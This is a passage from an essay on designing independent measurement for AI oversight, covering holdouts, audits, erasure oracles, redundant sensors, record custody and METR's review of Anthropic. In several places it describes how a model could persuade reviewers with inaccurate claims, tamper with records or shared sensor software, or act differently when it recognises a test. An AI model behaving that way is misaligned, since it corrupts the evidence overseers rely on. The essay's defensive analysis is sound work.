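A probe might reveal latent knowledge, which is information that a model's internal activity contains but its reports leave out. In the *Sleight of Word* tests, the internal signal was much more informative than the models' answers. But the researchers could interpret that signal because they had made the alterations and knew where they were.

The 2023 benchmark shows what can go wrong without such knowledge. On the stories about an AI with a profit target, some probes trained on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. These probes had picked up a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. Reversing a probe that scores 0.3 would give one that scores 0.7, but developers need cases with known outcomes to know that they should reverse it. Roger and colleagues had held back the true outcomes,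 so they could see the error, and they also used those outcomes to choose which methods to feature in the paper. A developer with only the trusted cases and the measurements could have confidently deployed a probe that ranked cases backwards.

A more basic problem is that the model may not contain the information we want to read. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the hope that we could learn to detect when a model makes the same prediction for different reasons. A model may predict a smiling face on camera because somebody is happy, or because somebody has fed the camera a convincing fake, and what happens inside the model may differ between the two cases.

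ARC explains why this might fail with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It takes a smaller number a, multiplies n copies of it together, divides the result by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, and almost all other numbers fail for at least some. But rare exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Somebody who knew primes only as the numbers that pass this test would accept 561 as prime, and studying the test's calculations might not help, because the test never works out the factors.

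Similarly, a model might predict good readings without calculating anything that reveals whether they are genuine. If there is no efficient way to tell genuine readings from false ones, neither honest answers from the model nor a better understanding of its internals would provide one. The analogy isn't conclusive, since mathematicians eventually found tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knows of no clear case where such a difference is impossible to detect efficiently. Still, the post estimated only about a 20 percent chance that a general theorem would rule out the problem.

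Reading a model's internals could still provide useful warnings, because it takes much less work than inspecting every outcome. But developers have to keep checking these readings against independently measured outcomes, as they would with any other proxy.

### The human judge as an instrument

People often judge a model's work by reading its explanations or talking to it, which makes them part of the measuring instrument. If the explanation or conversation changes their opinion for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, the measurement is wrong.

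Models can change people's opinions very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader moved these ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

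| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the effect of professional canvassers.

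The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. For anyone who uses human judgement as a measuring instrument, the most worrying result is that accuracy hardly mattered. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

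Among participants who took part again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for oversight, because a reviewer may approve a model within an hour of the conversation.

Influence in everyday use can be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of them to a version that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation, and at most once per session. Others kept the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

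Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is not distinguishable from zero (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a combined three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, the policy had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. But low exposure can't fully explain the difference. Even if the entire effect came from that 60 percent, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth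 of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

The result is reassuring about chatbots that slip political arguments into other conversations, but less so about oversight. When a reviewer questions a model about its own work, the whole conversation is about that subject, which is closer to the open condition. Neither study tested trained reviewers or discussions of a model's own work, so the size of the effect in oversight is unknown. But since listeners were so poor at noticing false claims, reviewers should check a model's claims against records it didn't write before discussing those claims with it.

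## How can a measurement channel be kept out of the model's reach?

Checking a model's claims against records it didn't write helps only if the model hasn't influenced those records in some other way. It could have affected which cases people measured, what happened in those cases, or what the instruments and staff recorded. Each design below blocks only one or two of these three routes.

### Holdouts

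A holdout is a randomly chosen set of cases on which nobody uses the predictor's output. A hospital, for example, would treat held-out patients as it did before it had the model. The predictor can't affect which cases are in the holdout, because the choice is random, and it can't change their outcomes if nobody sees its output. But a model that can edit patient records could still change the recorded outcomes of held-out patients.

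An operator has to create a holdout deliberately. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn that patients who received a score but no treatment can't serve as one, because they mostly have low scores.

The paper argues for holdouts by comparing how total harm grows with the population. If a score stays slightly wrong, it affects everyone who receives it, so the total harm grows in proportion to the population. A holdout harms the people who go without a score and those whose updated score is still imperfect. Under the paper's assumptions, that total grows only as the two-thirds power of the population. If the population is a thousand times larger, a persistent bias does a thousand times as much harm, but a well-sized holdout does only a hundred times as much.

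The best size for a holdout depends on its purpose. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wanted enough data to retrain ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout was about 10,300 women, or 2.6 percent. A second method gave 13,300, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases differed by only 8 out of about 8,170, so the exact size matters little near the best value. The researchers used synthetic data designed to resemble the original patient data, which they didn't have.

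An operator who wants to detect a change in risk can use a rule of thumb that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe as widely adopted. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases needed in each of two groups is about

n = 16·p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table applies it to a predictor that handles 10,000 cases a week.

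| Rates to tell apart | Cases per group | Weeks with a 1% holdout | Weeks with a 5% holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 10% and 15% | 700 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,900 | 39 | 8 |
| 10% and 11% | 15,000 | 150 | 30 |

The rule assumes groups of equal size, as when an operator compares the latest held-out cases with the same number of earlier ones. If the operator instead compares a small holdout with the much larger group that receives predictions, the holdout needs about half as many cases, because the larger group adds almost no sampling error.

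Whether 39 weeks is too slow depends on how fast the error grows. Suppose the risk without treatment starts at 10 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point a week. With a 1 percent holdout, the average of the latest 3,900 cases reaches 12 percent after about 39 weeks, when the actual risk is 13.9 percent. With a 5 percent holdout, the average reaches 12 percent after about 24 weeks, when the actual risk is 12.4 percent. Holding out five times as many cases saves only 15 weeks because the risk itself takes 20 weeks to reach 12 percent.

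If the change compounds, a larger holdout saves less time but prevents more error. Suppose the risk is half a point too high and the excess grows by 25 percent a week. By the same rule, a 1 percent holdout would probably detect it after about 13 weeks, when the excess had reached roughly 10 points, and a 5 percent holdout after about 10 weeks, at roughly 4 points. These figures all exclude the wait for each outcome, which could be a year for a loan.

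### Who goes without the prediction

A randomised drug trial is usually justified by real doubt about whether the drug works. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that this justification doesn't apply to withholding a score that is known to help. The people in the holdout give up a benefit so that the score stays accurate for everyone else.

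The paper compares two real models. SPARRA, a Scottish score, predicts a patient's risk of emergency admission over a year, and family doctors consider it along with many other factors. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so a holdout may be defensible even without asking each patient. The Epic Sepsis Model updates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missed alert could be fatal. These patients are often too ill to consent freely. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a holdout there would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

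They also expect inaccurate scores to be more dangerous where going without a score is more dangerous. Holdouts are therefore hardest to justify where an undetected failure would do the most damage. A hospital in that position can still collect evidence while it introduces the model. A study in Wales randomised the order in which family practices started using a model that predicts emergency admissions, and used the practices that hadn't started as the comparison. But this evidence stops once the last practice has started.

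Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers differ from other patients in ways that may not be recorded. Choosing whole hospitals at random gives every patient in a hospital the same care, but that care then depends on where people live, and a few hospitals may not represent the rest.

Companies face similar limits. In two of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, teams said they kept a holdout. One team called it "control traffic", for which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. In two other groups, regulation or business risk had prevented teams from withholding the model's decisions.

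### Spillover

A holdout also fails if the predictor's influence reaches it indirectly. Suppose a song averages 10 plays per hundred listeners without promotion and 20 with it. If held-out listeners hear about the song from friends, they may average 13, and promotion will then appear to add 7 plays instead of 10.

Spillover can also happen through training data. When a company tests two recommendation algorithms on different users, both often train on the same pool of data, so each learns from the other's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for this in a global recommender system. Randomly chosen countries got an algorithm that boosted recently published content, and the rest kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose users had previously watched or read more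 of the same content as users in the boosted countries also engaged more with the boosted content, as we would expect if the old algorithm had learned from the new one's users.

The remedies have drawbacks too. If each algorithm trains only on its own users' data, an algorithm that serves 1 percent of users has very little to learn from and performs worse for that reason alone, which makes its rival look better than it is. Brennan and colleagues also tested assigning clusters of similar users together, which keeps most of the shared learning within one group but depends on finding good clusters. Completely isolating the two groups would remove the problem, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this is often infeasible.

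### Randomised audits

Many companies use an automatic test to decide which changes to an AI system to release. They run the changed system on a set of tasks, often with a language model as the judge, and release the change if the score rises enough. This is much faster than an experiment with real users. A randomised audit takes a random sample of the cases the test would have decided alone and gives each one a full outside check.

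In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) explains why such a test needs audits. In the main example, which is hypothetical, a company keeps changing a customer-support agent. The test score is the share of sampled replies that resolve the customer's problem. The real outcome is the share of customers who need neither human help nor a second contact within seven days. The company releases a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02, and runs a live experiment if the result is in between. These limits keep the chance of a wrong decision to 10 percent or less and let the company decide on about a fifth of all changes without an experiment.

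Once the company adopts this rule, the automatic test determines which changes get measured, and the company observes real outcomes only for the changes in between. Schultzberg proved that the results of those experiments are compatible with any rate of harmful releases, from none to all of them. The company may therefore never find out if large gains in the score stop helping customers.

Audits restore the missing outcomes:

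1. The company randomly selects a fixed share of the changes that the rule would release. Each gets a live experiment while the release goes ahead, so the audit causes no delay.
2. It compares the measured outcome with the rule's prediction. In the example, audited changes should raise the resolution rate by an average of 0.38 percentage points.
3. It divides each difference by the spread expected from chance and adds up the evidence that outcomes are falling short.
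4. If the evidence passes a set limit, the company stops releasing changes on test scores alone.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, raising the score beyond a certain point makes the real outcome worse. Without audits, the company releases about 19 changes per period, and 31 percent of them are harmful. Monitoring the remaining live experiments detects the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. Auditing 40 percent of releases detects it in 96 percent of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, and cuts the number of harmful releases per run after the sixth period from 59 to 23.

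An audit rate of 40 percent means only about eight audits per period in this simulation, so a company with more releases could audit a smaller share and learn as quickly. The simulated company kept re-estimating its rule, which the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover. Even so, false alarms occurred before the break in only 2.5 percent of runs.

### When the judge is the faulty instrument

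Auditing a random sample prevents the automatic test from choosing the cases, but each case must still be judged accurately. Using a language model as the judge could make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good answers and fails 95 percent of bad ones, and a new version of the system raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 percent. The judge would pass about 60 percent of the new version's answers, which would look like a decline if the earlier 63 percent had been measured accurately.

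| | Old version | New version | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 63% | 65% | +2.0 |
| Answers passed, if the judge is equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 |
| Answers passed, if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers | 58.55% | 58.3% | −0.25 |

In the middle row, the judge's scores show an improvement, but a smaller one than the real one. In the last row, a three-point difference in the judge's accuracy reverses the sign. This could happen if the judge gives higher scores to a style of writing that the new version uses less. Scoring more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. To correct the result, people need to label a sample of answers from both versions and measure the judge's accuracy on each.

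Even a precise score may have little to do with the outcome. Schultzberg tested the release rule on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments by an American media company. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the effect on clicks. To release a change without a live experiment, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change went to an experiment.

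This is weak evidence about language models as judges, because a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. But it does show that the rule can detect a useless score, provided the company has past experiments to compare the score with.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that changes what a predictor's training rewards, whereas holdouts and audits only measure the predictor. The predictor answers every question, and a random draw determines what happens to the answer. Usually, the system shuts the predictor down without a reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, in what the paper calls an erasure, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the predictor for accuracy.

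A forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome through its readers, so the predictor gains no reward by trying to manipulate them. With a suitable scoring rule, the best forecast is the average outcome expected if nobody reads it. The random draw also prevents the predictor from choosing which cases count. But the design assumes that the predictor can't tamper with the automatic scorer and that it optimizes only the reward for the current question.

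In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on public ones. By the experiment's formula, even a perfectly trained network would underestimate the profits of companies with public forecasts by an average of 3.75.

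Whether this gap matters depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk without an alert, which is the forecast the erasure design rewards. But to decide how many beds to prepare, the hospital needs to know what will happen after doctors respond to the alerts. The forecast would be too high for that purpose even after perfect training, so the hospital would need a separate estimate of the doctors' effect.

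The training signal is also scarce. If the system erases 1 percent of forecasts, it has to make 100,000 to get 1,000 it can learn from. Erasing more forecasts speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer answers. The erased cases must also produce a real outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

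The design can fail completely when several predictors forecast the same thing. The paper warns against asking a second predictor the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first may then forecast the effect of the second one's answer. The same problem could arise between competitors. Suppose a song would get 10 thousand plays a day on its own, and two music services each add plays equal to half their own forecast. Each service trains only on days when its own forecast is hidden, but the other's is usually still in use. Each therefore learns to predict 10 thousand plus half of the other's forecast, and both settle at 20 thousand. They would learn the correct figure of 10 thousand if they hid their forecasts on the same days, but if each independently hides its forecast on 1 percent of days, both are hidden on only one day in 10,000.

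### Redundant sensors

The designs so far assume that the reading has not been corrupted. Using several sensors that measure the same quantity can protect against a corrupted one. If up to q of them may be wrong in any way, the median is still reliable as long as there are at least 2q + 1 sensors. Three thermometers can tolerate one bad reading, and five can tolerate two. Two thermometers can reveal an error by disagreeing, but they can't show which one is wrong.

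Secure state estimation, a branch of control theory, extends this to systems where each sensor measures only part of the state. For a linear system without noise, an estimator can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors only if removing any 2q sensors would still leave a set that determines the state.

To see why, suppose that two states, A and B, produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. If the true state is A, an attacker can make half of those 2q sensors report what they would in state B. If the true state is B, an attacker can make the other half report what they would in state A. All the readings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell the two states apart.

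The total number of sensors can therefore be misleading. Suppose a ship has four sensors for its east–west position and two for its north–south position. It has six sensors, but it can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor, because removing the two north–south sensors leaves its north–south position unknown.

The result also depends on the limit of q, which is realistic only if the sensors fail for separate reasons. If each of three sensors fails independently 1 percent of the time, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10,000. If they also share software that fails 0.5 percent of the time, all three fail together at least 50 times in 10,000. A model with access to that software could corrupt every reading by altering one program.

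Shared errors can also make channels look more reliable than they are, so agreement between two channels is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Schultzberg simulated a test score that truly explained 60 percent of the variation in real outcomes. When the random errors in the score and in the measured outcome had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rose to 98 percent. The simulated company then released 31 percent of changes on the score alone instead of 15 percent, and the share of harmful releases rose from 5.2 to 11.6 percent. Errors can be correlated in this way when a company calculates both figures from the same user sessions.

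Redundancy protects only the readings. Three accurate sales counters will all report zero sales for an item that the retailer didn't stock.

### Custody of instruments and records

The simplest protection against tampering is to give the model no way to change the instruments or the records. Besides denying it write access to a database, this means having a separate team run the instruments and keep the records, because the model's developers also have an interest in good scores.

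The order of events matters as well:

1. The predictor submits its forecast, and the record-keepers lock it.
2. They draw the cases for the holdout or audit, so that the predictor can't treat those cases differently.
3. They record and lock the outcome before the model or its developers see it.
4. Only then does anyone compare the two.

Developers who can see a disputed reading before it is final can argue for the interpretation that favours the model. Choosing the source of the outcome in advance, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do for their automatic scorer, leaves less room for such arguments. The record must also include every attempt, or nobody could detect selective reruns like those in Epoch AI's test.

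Record-keepers can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, to make later changes to a measurement file detectable. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. If the record-keepers give the code to an outside party on the day of the reading, anyone can later check whether the file has changed. But a hash can't show that the original reading was correct.

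People who record outcomes should not know what the model predicted. Suppose 20 percent of patients go into septic shock whether or not the hospital uses an alert. Doctors who have seen an alert look harder for shock and record 95 percent of the cases, while doctors who haven't record 85 percent. The records show shock in 19 percent of patients with alerts and 17 percent without, so an alert that has no effect on shock appears to cause it. The same error occurs when a judge is more accurate on one version of a system than on the other. The hospital could reduce the error by giving all patients the same blood tests and having reviewers who can't see the alerts decide which cases were shock.

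Separate custody protects the readings, but it can't prevent the predictor from influencing the outcomes. The custodians can also make mistakes or be persuaded by the people whose model they are checking.

### A support desk that combines them

Suppose a company's support desk receives 10,000 requests a week. For each request, a predictor estimates the chance that the customer would have to contact the company again within seven days if the request were assigned under the old rules. The company sends the requests with the highest estimates to its most experienced staff and uses software to answer many of the others.

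A separate records team locks each estimate on arrival, then draws 5 percent of requests at random. For these 500 requests, nobody sees the estimate, and the company follows the old rules. The team uses only the outcomes of these requests to score and retrain the predictor, as in the erasure design. If the predictor reduces repeat contacts from 12 to 10 percent, the holdout causes about 10 extra repeat contacts a week. The company would need about four weeks of requests, plus seven days for the last outcomes, to have a good chance of detecting that benefit.

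The company also tests every change to its answering software automatically. It runs live experiments on a random sample of the approved changes and compares the results with the test's predictions.

Repeat contacts alone would be a poor measure of success, because the software could reduce them by making the contact page harder to find or by telling customers that nothing more can be done. The company therefore hires a survey firm to ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved, and it counts refunds from its payment system. These two sources fail for different reasons, and neither the predictor nor the answering software can write to them. The survey firm doesn't know which customers were in the holdout.

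Spillover is still possible. Staff who see the estimates for most requests may learn to recognise difficult requests and give them extra attention in the holdout too, which would make the predictor look less useful than it is. The company could instead withhold the estimates from an entire team. But if it has 20 teams, a 5 percent holdout is a single team, and the company couldn't tell the predictor's effect from that team's strengths and weaknesses. Rotating the holdout among teams would even out those differences, but staff would bring what they had learned from the estimates into the holdout.

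## What should oversight require of measurement, and who should own it?

The company with the support desk pays for a holdout, a records team and a survey firm because it wants to know whether its predictor works. A company has little reason to pay for them if it would rather not know, or if its rivals save money by not checking. A regulator could remove the choice by making independent measurement a condition of deployment.

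### The argument from feedback control

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a blog post, argues in general for constantly measuring models that keep learning after release. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The post compares trying to give such a system exactly the right values beforehand to trying to reach Mars by aiming a rocket perfectly at launch. Turbulence and small variations in thrust would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft get there because sensors detect each departure from course and thrusters correct it.

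Regular measurement and correction can keep a growing error small. Suppose a model's departure from its intended behaviour starts at 0.01 and grows by a quarter with each round of retraining. After 40 rounds without correction, it is about 75. If the developers measure the departure after each round and remove half of it, it shrinks by 37.5% per round instead and soon becomes negligible. They don't need to know the starting error or why it grows.

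Feedback can also make things worse if it arrives late. If the developers base each correction on a reading that is two rounds old, the same rule produces growing swings, because they keep pushing after the departure has reversed. A gentler correction would still work at that delay. Once the readings are four rounds old, no fixed fraction works unless the developers also allow for the corrections they have already made. The post points out that developers, unlike rocket engineers, can pause the system after each round until the readings are in.

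One reader replied that a controller is only as good as the feedback it receives. Suppose the instrument in the example always reads 3 units too high. Even if the developers correct faithfully every time, the departure settles at 4 units below the target. Just before each correction it is 5 units below, but the instrument shows only 2, so the correction is too small.

The post proposes sensors including behavioural tests, attempts to provoke failures, and methods for interpreting a model's internal activity. It argues that AI systems are in theory almost totally observable, because people control the hardware and can read every number inside the model. But, as with probes, interpreting those numbers requires cases with known outcomes, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The control argument is therefore a good reason to require feedback and an even better reason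 to examine its source.

Another reader objected that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, so developers couldn't recognise a good course even with good sensors. That is a fair objection to the rocket analogy, but it matters less for a predictor of septic shock or loan defaults, where people largely agree on what a good outcome is.

### Accurate figures that lose their meaning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction. It helps less with the goals behind them, such as preventing crime or living well. As the gap widens, society gets more of what it measures, and people find it harder to tell whether their lives are improving.

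*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to whole economies and states. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. GDP growth is therefore a rough sign that people are earning money and buying what they want. If AI systems did most of the work and directed most of the spending, GDP could rise quickly while less and less of it served human needs.

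The GDP figure could still measure output accurately after its relation to human welfare had changed, like the blood marker's relation to disease. Detecting the change would require separate measurements of how people live.

Better measurement helps only if someone can act on the results. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people now influence the economy and the state partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. A state that taxed mainly AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might then be able to measure their own decline accurately but be unable to reverse it.

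This is an argument about incentives, and long-run data don't yet show the process happening. The paper itself reports that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If the argument is right, that share should fall early in the process, so governments could watch for a decline.

### Three objections to a measurement requirement

Some important effects can't be measured, such as whether a chatbot has made its users wiser, and a rule that covers only measurable effects could push companies to neglect the others. A regulator can reduce this risk by making each operator name the important effects it doesn't measure, and by giving affected people a way to report them. But some neglect will remain, because a company that must meet a target for refunds will probably focus more on refunds than on anything on a list of unmeasured effects. A measurement requirement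 is easiest to defend as a minimum, for harms that people can already recognise and count.

Measurement can also come too late. If 3,000 trial cases produce no disaster, we can rule out only disaster rates above about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A system that handled a million cases a week could still cause up to about a thousand disasters a week. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no rate to estimate beforehand.

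A regulator can at least limit how many cases a system handles before the first outcomes arrive. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a week and learns about repayment after a year will have made 520,000 decisions before the first week's results arrive. Limiting it to 500 applicants until then would delay the benefits but cap the damage. Where a single failure would be intolerable, the decision to deploy has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand, and sometimes the right decision is not to deploy.

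Holdouts also deny some people a benefit. Chislett and colleagues' two examples suggest that this may be acceptable for a yearly risk score but not for a sepsis alert, so it would be wrong to require a holdout everywhere. The regulator could instead accept a staggered introduction, or a full check of randomly chosen cases, as long as the operator explains how the predictor still influences the data. A full check doesn't have to deny anyone treatment, but it can't show what would have happened without the prediction.

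### When people game the measure

A fourth objection is that a measure stops being useful once people have something to gain from a good score. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. It cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. AI developers could do the same deliberately, and a model trained for high scores could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Tests can also leak into training data accidentally, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with several standard benchmarks and GPT-4.

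The usual response is to write a harder test. Gasser and colleagues want institutions that also notice when their own instruments are losing fidelity and investigate why. They suggest watching for four signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale
- shrinking differences between the best systems
- test material in the training data
- gains on a benchmark that real outcomes don't match

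To act on these signs, they propose regular independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that retire a benchmark unless somebody shows it still works. They also reject single overall scores, because a system can become more accurate and less fair at the same time.

The fourth sign is the most informative, and it depends on independent measurement. Scores can reach the top of the scale because developers gamed the test or because their systems mastered the task, and evaluators can distinguish the two only by measuring outcomes outside the test. Such measurements are scarce. According to Gasser and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in March 2026 that monitoring after deployment was still underdeveloped, with far more money and attention going to tests before release.

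A measure decays under pressure only if somebody can influence the reading and gains by doing so, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they treat the decay of every measure as inevitable. A weather forecast doesn't change tomorrow's air pressure, so a barometer needs calibration but not a sunset clause. They also write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, but any such adaptation doesn't last if the model's weights are fixed. Test results affect the next version when developers train on them or release whichever version scored best, so a regulator can protect a measure by keeping some readings out of both training and release decisions.

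### What METR could and couldn't see

The most detailed recent example of outside access to an AI company comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's effort was equal to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI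 speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

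When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation would be an example of the problem Gasser and colleagues describe, but the index alone can't show which explanation is right.

The access revealed how close Anthropic's central estimate of AI's effect on research speed was to a factor of 2, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's publications. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, which was consistent with the public statement, but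 added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The line mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

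Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

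A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

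Byrne's distinction is useful. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research could well speed it up elsewhere. That reason applies much less to sharing the evidence with a committee that promises not to publish it, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

The three conditions of independence can apply to a company as well as to a predictor. METR formed its own judgement, but the benchmark scores, the compute records and the people it interviewed were all Anthropic's. If a log was incomplete, METR's conclusion could contain the same error. Its comparison with other developers' models was a partial check, and gave a noticeably lower figure.

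Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued six weeks earlier that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because outsiders can then evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

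Publishing everything would conflict with keeping tests out of training data. An evaluator can avoid most of this conflict by publishing its methods immediately and its test cases only after retiring them. If it draws the cases at random, it can also publish the selection rule without revealing which cases come next.

### Access by permission

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. These are sensible conditions for evaluators, but they don't settle who owns the instruments. An evaluator that relies on a company's permission also still has a reason not to offend it.

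The company can also withhold that permission. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. In a parliamentary answer on 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the institute tests most leading models but can't compel the testing of any. A developer can then decide which cases get measured by choosing which of its models to submit.

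### What the rules require

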